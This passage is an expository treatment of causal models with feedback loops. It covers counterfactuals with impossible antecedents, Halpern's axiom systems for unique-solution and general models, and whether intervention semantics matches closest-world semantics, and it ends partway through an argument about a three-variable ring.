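Preventing this requires a severe restriction. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be what each firm loses when the other enters, with gains counted as negative losses. If θ₁ and θ₂ have the same sign, the model has two solutions for some values of e₁ and e₂, and if they have opposite signs, it has none for some values. So if e₁ and e₂ can take any value, the model is coherent and complete only if θ₁θ₂ = 0. This means that at least one firm must be unaffected by the other's entry, which removes the loop.

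Before any intervention, the switch model is coherent and complete, and it fails only after A←1 or A←2. Galles and Pearl's definition of a causal model requires rejecting it for those two failures, which also discards the 34 settings of its variables that leave exactly one solution.

Rejection is justified if someone could set A to 1 and B and C would then settle at definite values. Those values could not satisfy both equations, so at least one equation must be wrong when A is 1. If B and C need not settle, the equations may be right.

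### Following a process that never settles

In that case the absence of a solution is itself information about the system, namely that it has no resting state. To say more, we can use Halpern's time-indexed version of the equations, in which each variable takes its next value from the current values of the others. With A held at 1:

Bₜ₊₁ = Cₜ, Cₜ₊₁ = 1 − Bₜ

If both variables start at 0 and update together, they go through the following steps:

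| Step t | Bₜ | Cₜ | Next B (= Cₜ) | Next C (= 1 − Bₜ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

At step 4 the pair returns to its starting values, so it repeats every four steps. The same happens from any starting point, because Bₜ₊₂ = Cₜ₊₁ = 1 − Bₜ means that B flips every two steps and returns to its earlier value after four.

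The time-indexed model has no loops, so counterfactuals about particular steps have ordinary truth values. If A had been 1 from step 0 on, B would have been 1 at step 2, 0 at step 4, and 1 at step 102. B would also never stop changing, and it would be 1 half the time. For such a system, the claim "B would be 1" is incomplete because it doesn't specify a time, much like the claim that a blinking light would be on.

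Some of these answers depend on how the variables update. If B changes first in each round and C responds to its new value, the rounds end alternately at (0, 1) and (1, 0). B and C still never settle, but they differ at the end of every round, whereas with simultaneous updates they are equal half the time.

Whether they settle depends on which values they can take. If B and C can be anything from 0 to 1, and each moves gradually toward the value its equation gives, the pair spirals in to B = C = 1/2, which satisfies both equations. Similarly, a heater that can only be on or off may have to keep switching where one that can run at half power would settle at a steady level. Deutsch's time loops also yield one half, but there it is the weight of each value in a mixture. A bit that has to equal its own opposite has no consistent single value, but it can be in a consistent state that is an equal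 mixture of 0 and 1.

For a thermostat, one can measure both the updating rule and the starting state. But if the equations describe a one-off game or a logical relation, there may be no updating process to trace.

### The dispute over impossible antecedents

Philosophers have argued for decades about whether counterfactuals with impossible antecedents, such as "if Hobbes had squared the circle, ...", should count as vacuously true. On Lewis's account they all do, because no possible world makes their antecedents true.

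Williamson defends this result by assuming that the truth of a counterfactual depends only on which possible worlds make the antecedent true and which of those also make the consequent true. If the antecedent is impossible, there are no worlds of either kind, whatever the consequent is, so all counterfactuals with impossible antecedents must have the same truth value. Some of them have a consequent that just repeats the antecedent, and these ought to be true, so they are all true. Lewis had earlier argued that a counterfactual ought to be true whenever its antecedent logically implies its consequent, and that a contradiction logically implies everything.

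Williamson's argument applies word for word to A←1 if we replace "worlds" with "solutions". Each alternative to vacuous truth drops one of the argument's premises. The existence-plus-all reading drops the premise that "if A were 1, A would be 1" must be true. Following the process over time drops the premise that truth depends only on the solutions, because the updating rule also matters.

The best-known counterexample to vacuous truth comes from Daniel Nolan. Ill children living high in the Andes surely would not have cared if Hobbes had squared the circle in secret, since they would never have heard of it. Yet if every counterfactual with an impossible antecedent is true, it is also true that they would have cared. Berto and colleagues avoid this result by adding impossible worlds to Lewis's possible ones. Any collection of statements can be true at an impossible world, even a collection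 that breaks the laws of logic. "They would have cared" is then false, because "they care" is not true at some of the closest worlds where Hobbes succeeds.

Williamson replies that our reaction to the example comes from a usually reliable habit. Once we accept "they would not have cared", we reject the opposite statement, and we are right to do so whenever the antecedent is possible. We make a similar mistake when we reject "every golden mountain is a valley", which is true because there are no golden mountains.

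Berto and colleagues object that people don't consistently show this habit. "If it were raining and not raining, it would be raining" and "... it would not be raining" both seem true, while "... it would be Tuesday" and "... it would not be Tuesday", with the same antecedent, both seem false. Torza (2026), in *Does Williamson's Suppositional Heuristic Have a Problem with Counterpossibles?*, proposes a weaker habit, on which we reject one of two inconsistent statements only if the supposition is consistent. This fits the first pair and is compatible with all counterfactuals with impossible antecedents being true. However, it also removes Williamson's explanation of why "they would have cared" seems false in the Hobbes example, where the supposition is impossible.

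Suppose someone who was asked for 5 + 7 answered 11. Williamson argues that this answer would have been right if 5 + 7 were 13. In that case 5 + 6 would be 12, and eleven more such steps would make 0 equal to 1, so a person with no right answers would have one. Berto and colleagues reply that this reasoning changes one sum and keeps the rest of arithmetic fixed, and that whether we should do so depends on the context. We do keep arithmetic fixed when proving that there is no largest prime, and then it is true that if p were the largest prime, p! + 1 would be prime, and also true that it would be composite.

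A modeller who computes A←1 has made the same choice as the mathematician. The equations for B and C stay in force by definition. They make C equal to 1 when B is 0 and equal to 0 when B is 1, but they also make B equal to C, so they have no solution.

### When the antecedent is possible

However, A = 1 is possible, since 1 is one of the three values that A can take, and A←1 together with B←0 leaves a solution. But A cannot be 1 while both remaining equations hold, so it matters whether we are supposing only that A is 1 or also that those equations hold.

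Quine gave two examples about what Caesar would have done if he had led the troops in Korea. In one he would have dropped atom bombs, and in the other he would have fired catapults. Each seems right in some conversations, and Vander Laan recounts two explanations that Lewis considered. The context may add an unspoken clause to the antecedent, such as "and had known about modern weapons". Or the antecedent may be just what the speaker says, and the context determines which similarities to the actual world matter most. Lewis preferred the second explanation.

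If "if A were 1" implicitly includes "and B and C still obeyed their equations", its antecedent is impossible, and the dispute over impossible antecedents fully applies. Without that clause, both sides of the dispute deny that counterfactuals with this antecedent are vacuously true. Williamson accepts that two opposite counterfactuals can both be true only if their antecedent is impossible. In the semantics that Berto and colleagues present, a counterfactual with a possible antecedent is evaluated using only possible worlds, and no possible world makes both "B = 0" and "B ≠ 0" true.

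Lewis thought an analysis had gone wrong if it made a counterfactual with a possible antecedent vacuously true. On one analysis, a counterfactual is true if its consequent holds in the single closest world where its antecedent holds, and vacuously true if there is no such world. If a world where Bizet and Verdi are both French ties for closest with one where both are Italian, it is vacuously true that if they had been compatriots they would have been Ukrainian. Lewis therefore allowed ties, but "if I were over 7 feet tall" raised another problem. For any world in which he is a little over 7 feet, there is a closer one in which he is over by less, so no world is closest. He revised the analysis again because it made it vacuously true that he would bump his head on the sky.

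When the laws of nature would otherwise exclude an antecedent, Lewis allows a brief, local suspension of those laws. In the switch model, this means finding the least disruptive way to have A = 1 without satisfying every equation. Each of the four combinations of B and C breaks exactly one of the two remaining equations. If we count only broken equations, all four tie, so "B would be 0" and "B would be 1" are both false, while "B would be 0 or 1" is true. If we break the tie by counting changes from the actual state (0, 0, 0), the closest assignment is (1, 0, 0), so B would be 0.

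These answers are not vacuous, but they no longer describe the intervention A←1, which by definition replaces only the equation for A. Someone who wants to keep the other equations can still call "B would be 0" vacuously true, but should not offer it as a prediction. Williamson makes a similar point about conversation. Even if Hobbes would have become Lord Chancellor if he had squared the circle, a speaker who knows why this is true should instead say that he could not have squared it, because listeners will otherwise assume some political connection. For A←1, the corresponding statement is that ⟨A←1⟩*true* is false. A listener who hears only "B would be 0" may plan for B to be 0, and an agent that derives such a statement about its own action can be misled in the same way.

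## Drawing inferences: Halpern's axioms for unique-solution and general models

We can often infer a counterfactual from others we already accept, without solving the equations again. Suppose that in the forest-fire model lightning strikes and the arsonist stays at home. Without the lightning, there would have been no dropped match and no fire. It seems safe to conclude that there would also have been no fire if someone had prevented the lightning and locked up the arsonist, since the arsonist would not have dropped a match anyway.

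An axiom system is a list of basic principles from which we can derive such inferences. An agent that reaches its counterfactuals by proof needs a correct list. A short list is enough for models in which every intervention leaves one solution. Most of that list fails in general models, including a rule that Halpern thought would still hold.

### Rules for models with one solution

Galles and Pearl named three rules. Composition, the rule used in the forest example, means that setting a variable to the value it would have anyway changes nothing else. Effectiveness means that a variable has the value we set it to. Reversibility matters for loops, and we use it when we look for an equilibrium where two curves cross. For example, if fixing the price at 10 made households demand 50 units, and fixing the quantity at 50 made the price 10, then the market left alone would have a price of 10 and a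 quantity of 50.

Pearl has claimed in informal presentations that composition and effectiveness are all one needs for recursive models. *Team semantics for interventionist counterfactuals and causal dependence* (2017) points out that the original system also contains the axioms of definiteness and uniqueness, as well as "the rules of logic".

Halpern listed all the axioms. Below, S←s stands for the setting already in force, if any, and [ ]φ means that φ holds in every solution when we set nothing.

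- C0: every tautology of propositional logic.
- C1 (equality): [S←s](X = x) ⇒ ¬[S←s](X = x′), if x and x′ differ. If X would be x, then it is false that X would be something else.
- C2 (definiteness): [S←s](X = x₁) ∨ … ∨ [S←s](X = xₖ), where x₁ to xₖ are all the values X can take. There is some value that X would have.
- C3 (composition): [S←s](W = w) ∧ [S←s](Y = y) ⇒ [S←s, W←w](Y = y). If W would be w and Y would be y, then Y would still be y if we also set W to w.
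- C4 (effectiveness): [S←s, X←x](X = x). If we set X to x, X would be x.
- C5 (reversibility): [S←s, W←w](Y = y) ∧ [S←s, Y←y](W = w) ⇒ [S←s](Y = y), for two different variables W and Y. If setting W to w would make Y equal y, and setting Y to y would make W equal w, then Y would be y without either setting.

The only rule for deriving new statements is modus ponens: from φ and φ ⇒ ψ, infer ψ.

Reversibility is the least obvious of these, but its proof is short. By assumption, W is w and Y is y both in the solution we get by setting W to w and in the solution we get by setting Y to y. Both solutions therefore satisfy the equations that remain when we set W and Y together. Those equations have only one solution, so the two are the same assignment. This assignment satisfies Y's own equation, which still applied when we set only W, and W's own equation, which still applied when we set only Y.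 It is therefore also the solution when we set neither.

In *From Causal Models To Counterfactual Structures*, Halpern later added the condition that W and Y must differ, noting that Galles and Pearl and the original list had both left it out. Without this condition, W and Y could both be the variable A of the switch model. The premises of C5 then reduce to "if A were 1, A would be 1", which C4 guarantees, and the conclusion is that A is 1 without any intervention. The same argument shows that A is 2, which contradicts C1, so the list as first printed was inconsistent if taken literally.

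An axiom system is sound for a class of models if every statement we can derive from it is true in all of those models, and complete if we can derive every statement that is true in all of them. Halpern proved that C0 to C5 are sound and complete for unique-solution models. The theorem covers what we can call the simple language, whose statements combine simple counterfactuals such as [S←s](X = x) with "and", "or" and "not".

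Galles and Pearl had proved a similar theorem for models whose variables have a known, fixed causal order. Their language seems to have contained only conjunctions of simple counterfactuals. Axiom C1 needs a negation and C2 needs a disjunction, so neither can be written in that language. A proof of a statement in the language may therefore need intermediate statements that the language can't express.

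Halpern adds another axiom for recursive models whose order is not given in advance. Here, X affects Y if, in some context and with some setting of other variables, setting X changes the value of Y.

- C6 (recursiveness): if X₀ affects X₁, X₁ affects X₂, and so on up to Xₖ, then Xₖ does not affect X₀.

C5 follows from C3 and C6, so C0 to C4 with C6 are complete for recursive models. A model can fail to be recursive even if no two variables affect each other. Halpern's example has three variables in a ring, with values 0, 1 and 2, where each variable is 2 if the next one is 1 and is 0 otherwise. Setting a variable to 1 changes the one before it to 2, but the influence stops there because a 2 has no effect on the other variables. No two variables affect each other, yet the three form a loop. Longer rings of the same kind show that C6 has to cover loops of every length.

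### Which rules fail in general models

The switch model breaks four of the five rules C1 to C5. After A←1, the equations for B and C have the form X = Y and Y = 1 − X, and after A←2 they have the form X = Y and Y = X. If A←1 or A←2 is the setting already in force, the rules fare as follows on the all-solutions reading:

| Rule | After A←1 (no solution) | After A←2 (two solutions) |
|---|---|---|
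| C1 | fails: B would be 0, and B would be 1 | holds |
| C2 | holds vacuously | fails: it is not true that B would be 0, nor that B would be 1 |
| C3 | fails: B and C would both be 0, but setting B to 0 makes C equal 1 | holds |
| C4 | holds vacuously | holds |
| C5 | holds vacuously | fails: setting B or C to 1 makes the other 1, but neither has to be 1 |

C1 fails exactly when there is no solution, so it amounts to assuming that a solution exists, even though it looks like a harmless fact about equality. C2 fails for some variable exactly when there are several solutions. Halpern called C1 "uniqueness" in an early draft of his paper, and Galles and Pearl adopted the name. He later decided, correctly, that C1 had nothing to do with uniqueness.

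The table shows that C3 (composition) fails, which is more surprising because Halpern wrote that composition is valid in general models, even on the all-solutions reading. Both [A←1](B = 0) and [A←1](C = 0) are vacuously true, but after A←1 and B←0 the only solution has C = 1.

One might blame vacuous truth for this and switch to the existence-plus-all reading, on which both premises are false. But composition can also fail when there is exactly one solution to start with. Let W, Y and Z take the values 0 and 1, with these equations:

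- W = Y
- Y = Z
- Z = Y if W = 0; Z = 1 − Y if W = 1

If Y were 1, the equations for W and Y would require W = 1 and Z = 1, but the last equation would make Z equal 0 when W = 1. So Y is 0, and the only solution has all three variables at 0. Setting W to 0, the value it already has, leaves the equations Y = Z and Z = Y, which also allow Y = Z = 1. So [ ](W = 0) and [ ](Y = 0) are true, but [W←0](Y = 0) is false.

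W can be read as a relief valve, open when W = 1, and Y as the pressure, high when Y = 1. High pressure opens the valve, and an open valve stops high pressure from sustaining itself. Without intervention, the pressure is low and the valve is closed. Holding the valve closed disables the mechanism that ruled out high pressure, even though the valve was already closed.

Halpern's explanation of C3 was that if W is w in all solutions, then setting W to w leaves the same solutions. None of the old solutions can disappear, because each already satisfies W = w. New ones can appear, however, since W's own equation no longer has to hold. (A model that never gains solutions in this way is called solution-conservative.)

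Under Galles and Pearl's original rule, if W would be w under an intervention, then Y would be y under that intervention if and only if Y would be y if we also set W to w. Halpern kept only the inference from the smaller intervention to the larger one, because the converse follows from it in unique-solution models. Suppose W would be w under the smaller intervention and Y would be y under the larger one. By C2, Y would have some value y′ under the smaller intervention. By C3, Y would also be y′ under the larger one, so by C1, y′ = y.

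In general models, the step that Halpern dropped is valid, but the step that Halpern kept can fail. If every solution has W = w, then each one remains a solution when W is set to w, so anything that holds in all solutions with W set to w also holds in all solutions without that intervention. On the all-solutions reading, we can therefore remove an intervention that sets a variable to the value it would have anyway, but we can't always add one.

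The mistaken remark is already in the 1998 conference version of Halpern's paper, and it seems never to have been explicitly corrected. *Reasoning About Causal Models With Infinitely Many Variables* (Halpern and Peters, 2022) lists how its axioms differ from those of 2000 but doesn't mention the remark. Beckers comes closest to a correction. Beckers lists composition for "some solution" and for "all solutions" as separate axioms, derives the all-solutions form only by assuming that there is at most one solution, and leaves it out of the complete list of axioms for models with loops. But Beckers doesn't say that the all-solutions form fails, and leaving it out would also make sense if it were merely redundant. Halpern's theorem for general models never relies on the all-solutions form.

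The valve example depends on its loop. Beckers proves that the all-solutions form is valid in loop-free models whose equations allow several values. Without a loop, nothing that W influences can influence W, so W's causes have the same possible values whether or not we set W. If those values allow only W = w, setting W to w leaves the solutions unchanged. According to Beckers, though, the rule fails in Barbero's system even without loops, as in the earlier case of the patient who was treated and recovered.

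### Axioms for general models

Halpern's axioms for general models use the full language, in which any compound statement φ may follow an intervention. Each of the rules C1 to C5 has a counterpart with the same number:

- D1 (functionality): [S←s](X = x ⇒ X ≠ x′), if x and x′ differ. No solution gives X two values.
- D2 (definiteness): [S←s](X = x₁ ∨ … ∨ X = xₖ). Every solution gives X one of its values.
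- D3 (composition): ⟨S←s⟩(W = w ∧ φ) ⇒ ⟨S←s, W←w⟩φ. If W is w and φ holds in some solution, then φ holds in some solution when we also set W to w.
- D4 (effectiveness): the same as C4.
- D5 (reversibility): ⟨S←s, Y←y⟩(W = w ∧ Z = z) ∧ ⟨S←s, W←w⟩(Y = y ∧ Z = z) ⇒ ⟨S←s⟩(W = w ∧ Y = y ∧ Z = z), where W and Y differ and Z stands for all the variables other than W, Y and those in S.

D0 again covers the tautologies, and D6 is the counterpart of C6.

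D1 and D2 differ from C1 and C2 only in where the brackets go, but this keeps them valid when an intervention leaves no solution or several. D1 holds vacuously after A←1, because there are no solutions in which B could have two values. D2 holds after A←2, because every solution gives B the value 0 or 1, even though B's value differs between solutions.

D3 is valid because a solution with W = w remains a solution when we replace W's equation with W = w. The premise has to put W = w and φ in the *same* solution. For example, after A←2, one solution has B = 0 and another has C = 1, but if we also set B to 0, C cannot be 1.

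D5 comes from the proof of reversibility. That proof used uniqueness to show that the solution with W set and the solution with Y set are the same assignment. Without uniqueness we have to assume it, which is the purpose of the clause Z = z. For example, let all variables be 0 or 1, and let the equations be:

- W = 1 exactly if Y = 1 and Z₁ = 0
- Y = 1 exactly if W = 1 and Z₁ = 1
- Z₁ = Z₂
- Z₂ = Z₁

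If we set Y to 1, W might be 1, when Z₁ and Z₂ are both 0. If we set W to 1, Y might be 1, but only when Z₁ and Z₂ are both 1. Without the clause, we could wrongly infer that W and Y might both be 1 with no intervention, which would require Z₁ to be both 0 and 1. The clause blocks this inference because no single choice of values for Z₁ and Z₂ satisfies both premises.

The loop X = Y, Y = X violates C5 but satisfies D5. Setting X to 1 makes Y equal 1, and setting Y to 1 makes X equal 1. D5 then implies only that both *might* be 1 if we set neither, which is true.

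Five further axioms have no C counterpart:

- D7 (distribution): [S←s]φ ∧ [S←s](φ ⇒ ψ) ⇒ [S←s]ψ. We may reason by modus ponens within the solutions.
- D8 (generalization): [S←s]φ, if φ is a tautology.
- D9 (unique solutions when one variable is free): ⟨S←s⟩*true* ∧ ([S←s](X = x₁) ∨ … ∨ [S←s](X = xₖ)), if S contains every variable except X.
- D10 (unique solutions): the same formula for any S.
- D11 (separability): ⟨S←s⟩(φ₁ ∧ … ∧ φₖ) ⇔ ⟨S←s⟩φ₁ ∧ … ∧ ⟨S←s⟩φₖ, if each φᵢ concerns a different context.

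Setting all variables but one always leaves exactly one solution (axiom D9). This holds in general models too, because each equation gives its variable one value for any values of the others. The axiom rules out equations like X = 1 − X, in which a variable depends directly on itself.

Beckers objects that D9 is the same controversial uniqueness assumption as D10, limited to a special case. The objection is fair if one thinks that a treated patient might or might not recover even once everything else in the model is settled. But D9 is much weaker than D10, because it makes each separate mechanism deterministic while still allowing the system as a whole to have no solution or several. Halpern suggested dropping D9 for coarse-grained models and expected the extension to be straightforward. Barbero wonders whether the word "straightforward" discouraged researchers from pursuing the extension,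 or whether they found the details harder than Halpern expected.

Axiom D10 turns general models into unique-solution models. Halpern and Peters split it into two parts that match the two ways the switch model fails. D10(a), ⟨S←s⟩*true*, requires at least one solution, and A←1 violates it. D10(b), ⟨S←s⟩φ ⇒ [S←s]φ, allows at most one, and A←2 violates it. Since "might φ" means "not would not-φ", D10(a) amounts to the principle that "would" implies "might", and D10(b) is conditional excluded middle.

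D11 is needed only because Halpern's original formulas could mention several contexts at once, as in "X would be 1 in context u and 0 in context u′". The solutions in one context don't affect those in another, so we can treat the parts separately. Later papers leave the context out of the formula, so *Causal Modeling With Infinitely Many Variables* (2021) drops D11, a technical axiom, and the completeness proof stays almost the same.

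With modus ponens included throughout, the complete systems are:

| Class of model | Simple language | Full language |
|---|---|---|
| recursive | C0–C4, C6 | D0–D11 |
| unique-solution | C0–C5 | D0–D5, D7–D11 |
| general | Halpern found none | D0–D5, D7–D9, D11 |

The completeness proof for general models also gives a method for finding solutions. The switch model has 16 interventions that leave exactly one variable free, and by D9 each of them has one solution. Those 16 results determine all the others. For example, two checks show whether (2, 1, 1) is a solution after A←2. Setting B to 1 as well gives C = 1, and setting C to 1 instead gives B = 1. Both checks succeed, so by D5 it is a solution. For (1, 0, 1) after A←1, setting B to 0 gives C = 1, but setting C to 1 gives B = 1 instead of 0. By D3, a solution must pass both checks, so this is not one. Halpern's proof likewise uses D9 to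 recover each equation from the axioms, then moves step by step from interventions that set many variables to interventions that set few.

The method depends on knowing which values occur together. Simple statements cannot always express this, so general models need the full language. The simple language can express that there is no solution, since "B would be 0, and B would be 1" is true only in that case. Halpern could not find a complete axiom system for the simple language over general models. He did not consider this gap important, because a language for such models should be able to describe both what holds in some solution and what holds in all of them.

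### How hard it is to check an inference

A statement is valid for a class of models if it is true in all of them, and satisfiable if it is true in at least one. An inference is safe if its premises and the negation of its conclusion are not satisfiable together, so we can check an inference by checking satisfiability.

If the variables and their values are fixed in advance, this takes time proportional to the length of the statement, because there are finitely many models and one can simply try them all. But there may be very many. With one context and the variables of the switch model, there are 81 possible equations for A and 64 each for B and C, which makes 331,776 models.

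The problem is more realistic when the variables are part of the input. Halpern proved that satisfiability is then NP-complete for recursive models, which puts it among the hardest problems for which a proposed answer can be checked quickly. It is at least that hard because ordinary propositional logic is a special case, in which each atomic sentence becomes a variable with the values 0 and 1. It is no harder because a proposed answer doesn't have to include whole equations, which could be very long. An order of the variables and the solution for each intervention mentioned in the statement are enough, and one can quickly check that these are consistent.

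Halpern proved only that the problem is NP-hard for unique-solution and general models. He believed it was NP-complete for them too, but could not prove it.

In recursive and unique-solution models, one can also ignore every variable that the statement doesn't mention. If a statement about three variables is satisfiable in a model with a hundred, it is satisfiable in a model with just those three. In general models this is false. Halpern's example is the statement

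⟨X←0⟩(Y = 0) ∧ ⟨X←0⟩(Y = 1)

or "if X were 0, Y might be 0, and Y might be 1". No model with only X and Y satisfies it, because once X is 0, the equation for Y gives Y a single value. But a third variable Z makes it satisfiable. Let each of the three variables be 1 exactly if the other two differ (the "exclusive or", or XOR, of the other two). After X←0, the equations reduce to Y = Z and Z = Y, which have two solutions.

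So when a statement about a general model looks contradictory, a variable it doesn't mention may make it possible. In the switch model, C is that variable for statements about A and B.

At least there is a limit to how many unmentioned variables one has to consider. Halpern proved that a single extra variable is enough, provided it has one value for each combination of values of the mentioned variables. The extra variable copies the current combination, and each mentioned variable looks at the copy and keeps its value only if the combination is one that should count as a solution. In effect, this gets around D9. A variable may not depend on itself directly, but it can do so by way of the copy. (If the original model is too small to make room for such a variable, one keeps all its variables, of which there are then only a few.)

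If we remove negation and disjunction from the simple language, as in Galles and Pearl's version, the satisfiability problem over general models may become trivial. All the remaining statements are vacuously true in a model where every intervention leaves no solution. D9 rules out a model quite like that when there are finitely many variables, but one always exists when there are infinitely many, so the statements are always satisfiable. Halpern took this as a sign that the language is too weak for general models.

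### Infinitely many variables

All these results assume finitely many variables with finitely many values. A temperature that changes continuously needs a separate variable for each moment, and each of those variables can take any real value. Halpern and Peters handle such systems by dropping the equations. Their generalized structural-equations models assign a set of outcomes to each context and intervention. The set may be empty or have several members, and the only requirement is that in every outcome, the variables we set have the values we gave them.

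This also shows what each of the earlier axioms contributes. For generalized models with finitely many variables and values, D0, D1, D2, D4, D7 and D8 are sound and complete. These axioms concern only logic, the possible values of variables and effectiveness. Each of the others adds a separate property:

| Axiom | Property of the model |
|---|---|
| D3 | an outcome survives if we also set some variables to the values they have in it |
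| D10(a) | every intervention has at least one outcome |
| D10(b) | every intervention has at most one outcome |
| D6, in a stronger form | there are no loops |

D6 needs strengthening because, when several outcomes are possible, looking at each variable separately can miss an influence. Halpern and Peters give an example with three variables A, B and C (not those of the switch model), each 0 or 1. Setting C to 0 makes A and B equal, and setting C to 1 makes them differ. In both cases A can be 0 or 1, and so can B, so C seems to affect neither of them. But C does affect which values they take together, and the stronger axiom tests for this.

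Halpern and Peters do not think D5 and D9 are meaningful for generalized models. Both axioms have to mention all or nearly all the variables, which a finite formula cannot do if there are infinitely many, and they don't find the underlying properties very interesting. Their view seems too dismissive when there are finitely many variables. If every intervention is allowed, a finite generalized model that satisfies D3, D5 and D9 always comes from a set of equations. D5 and D9 therefore help separate systems with replaceable mechanisms from arbitrary tables of outcomes.

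When some interventions are not allowed, Halpern's axioms for general models are still sound for models with equations, but they are no longer complete. In an example from Halpern and Peters, Suzy plays a game with two shells, and a dollar is under shell 1. She turns over one shell, and the house then turns over the other. If she picks shell 1, she wins the dollar, and if she picks shell 2, she wins nothing. Both shells end up turned over either way, so no equation can give her winnings as a function of which shells are turned over. Yet the model satisfies all the axioms if the only allowed interventions are Suzy's two choices. The axioms would rule it out only if we could also set both shells at once.

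If X has infinitely many values, D2 would be an infinitely long disjunction, which is not a formula. But leaving it out would cause a problem. No model satisfies all of the statements "there is a solution", "X would not be x₁", "X would not be x₂", and so on through all the values of X, yet any finite number of them are consistent.

Halpern and Peters replace D2 with a new rule of inference. The rule lets us conclude that ψ fails in every outcome of an intervention once we have shown that ψ rules out each value of X that our statements mention and one value that they do not. The unmentioned value can stand in for all the others because nothing in the statements distinguishes it from them. This works only if the language can express no relation between values other than whether they are equal. If it also contained "greater than", "X > 2" would rule out the mentioned value 2 and the unmentioned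 value 1, and the rule would wrongly let us conclude that X is never greater than 2.

The resulting system is sound and complete for generalized models of any size, with or without the properties in the table, as long as the language has names for only countably many variables, values and interventions. However, different models can still satisfy exactly the same formulas. For example, two models can share infinitely many variables that can each be 0 or 1. In one model, the outcomes are all the assignments in which only finitely many variables are 0, and in the other they are all those in which only finitely many are 1. The models have no outcome in common, but the same formulas are true in both because each formula mentions only finitely many variables, and both models allow every combination of values for any finite set of variables.

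## Checking whether the solutions behave like closest possible worlds

On the closest-world semantics of Stalnaker and Lewis, "if A were true, B would be true" is true if B holds in the worlds most similar to ours among those where A holds. The all-solutions reading has the same form, with the solutions after X←x in place of the closest worlds where X = x. The two match for recursive models, but with loops the match can fail even when every intervention leaves exactly one solution. Where they match, we can apply Lewis's logic to the equations and also reason from suppositions such as "if X or Y were 1", which no constant intervention expresses.

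### Solutions as worlds

In the version of closest-world semantics that Halpern uses, each world has its own transitive ordering of worlds by closeness to it. Every world is strictly closer to itself than any other world is, a requirement called centering. To compare this semantics with a causal model, Halpern treats each assignment of values to the variables as a world.

Several solutions then look like several equally close worlds. After A←2, the worlds (2, 0, 0) and (2, 1, 1) would be tied for closest to the actual world (0, 0, 0). Lewis's account allows such ties, but Stalnaker's does not.

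The equations determine which worlds count as close. Suppose that lightning strikes, the arsonist drops a match and the forest burns. If a fire needs both causes, the closest world without the match has no fire. A world with the fire but no match would differ from the actual one in only one value, but it counts as further away because it breaks the equation for the fire. So the closest world need not be the most similar one in the everyday sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers developed similarity analyses to study the logic of counterfactuals, and were not originally trying to say when particular counterfactuals are true. Equations can specify when they are true.

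Halpern proved that every recursive model has a matching closest-world structure, in which the same counterfactuals are true. The matching structures have no ties, and their variables can be ordered so that setting a later variable never changes an earlier one. Conversely, any structure with these two properties has a matching recursive model. We can recover each variable's equation by asking what value it would have for each setting of the variables before it.

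The match covers only counterfactuals whose antecedent is an intervention and whose consequent contains no further counterfactual. Suppose lightning alone has started a forest fire. "If the forest were burning, then if lightning had not struck, it would be burning" is true if we carry out the two interventions in turn, because the first removes the equation for the fire. The forest is in fact burning, but it would not be burning if lightning had not struck, so modus ponens fails. *Interventionist counterfactuals and the nearness of worlds*, which credits this result to Briggs, concludes that evaluating nested counterfactuals this way violates even weak centering, the condition that every world is among the closest to itself.

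Not every closest-world structure comes from equations. Halpern gives an example with three variables, X₁, X₂ and X₃, that can each be 0 or 1. The actual world is (0, 0, 0), the next closest is (1, 0, 0), the one after that is (1, 1, 1), and the rest are further away. If X₁ and X₂ were 1, X₃ would be 1, and if X₁ and X₃ were 1, X₂ would be 1. Reversibility (C5) then implies that X₂ would be 1 if X₁ alone were set to 1, but X₂ is 0 in the closest world where X₁ is 1. Choosing (2, 0, 0) as the closest solution after A←2 breaks reversibility in the same way, because also setting either B or C to 1 makes the other 1.

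### A cycle that no ordering can reproduce

Galles and Pearl, in *An axiomatic characterization of causal counterfactuals* (1998), concluded that recursive models impose no restrictions on counterfactuals beyond those of Lewis's framework. Models with feedback, they held, add reversibility. On this picture, anything that Lewis's logic rules out is also impossible in a unique-solution model. Halpern found a counterexample with three variables, each 0 or 1:

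- X₁ = 1 exactly if X₃ = 1 and X₂ = 0
- X₂ = 1 exactly if X₁ = 1 and X₃ = 0
- X₃ = 1 exactly if X₂ = 1 and X₁ = 0

If we picture the variables in a ring, each is on exactly when the one before it is on and the one after it is off. Without intervention, all three are 0. (If X₁ were 1, the first equation would require X₃ = 1 and X₂ = 0, but X₃ can be 1 only if X₂ is. The same goes for the others.)

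Now set X₁ to 1. The third equation gives X₃ = 0, since X₁ is not 0. The second then gives X₂ = 1, so the only solution is (1, 1, 0). By the same steps, X₂←1 leaves only (0, 1, 1), and X₃←1 leaves only (1, 0, 1). Setting one variable to 0 leaves all three at 0, and setting two determines the third. This is therefore a unique-solution model, and it satisfies

[X₁←1](X₂ = 1 ∧ X₃ = 0) ∧ [X₂←1](X₃ = 1 ∧ X₁ = 0) ∧ [X₃←1](X₁ = 1 ∧ X₂ = 0)

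No closeness ordering can make this formula true. The closest world with X₁ = 1 would be (1, 1, 0). X₂ is also 1 there, but the closest world with X₂ = 1 would be (0, 1, 1), so (0, 1, 1) must be closer than (1, 1, 0). By the same reasoning, (1, 0, 1) must be closer than (0, 1, 1), and (1, 1, 0) must be closer than (1, 0, 1). These three comparisons form a cycle, which a transitive ordering cannot contain.

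An even smaller model has the same defect. In the loop X = Y, Y = −X, over the values −1, 0 and 1, setting X to 1 gives (1, −1). Y is −1 in that world, but setting only Y to −1 gives (−1, −1). Similarly, setting only X to −1 gives (−1, 1), setting only Y to 1 gives (1, 1), and setting only X to 1 gives (1, −1) again. Each of these worlds would have to be closer to (0, 0) than the one before, which is impossible in a cycle.

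### Where Galles and Pearl's argument went wrong

Galles and Pearl derived all but one of the axioms in one of Lewis's lists from composition, effectiveness and reversibility. The remaining axiom has "or" in the antecedent of a counterfactual. They set it aside as irrelevant, because interventions set variables to definite values and no intervention corresponds to "X₁ = 1 or X₂ = 1".

Halpern's objection is that a proof may use such statements on the way to a conclusion that contains none. One of the principles of closest-world semantics is that "if P, then Q" and "if Q, then R" together imply "if P or Q, then R". (The closest world where P or Q holds is either a closest P-world, where Q is true, or a Q-world already. In both cases it is a closest Q-world, so R is true.) Applied to the ring:

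1. If X₁ were 1, X₂ would be 1, and if X₂ were 1, X₃ would be 1. So if X₁ or X₂ were 1, X₃ would be 1.
2. If X₃ were 1, X₂ would be 0. So if any of the three were 1, X₂ would be 0.
3. Starting elsewhere in the ring, we find in the same way that X₁ and X₃ would be 0 too.

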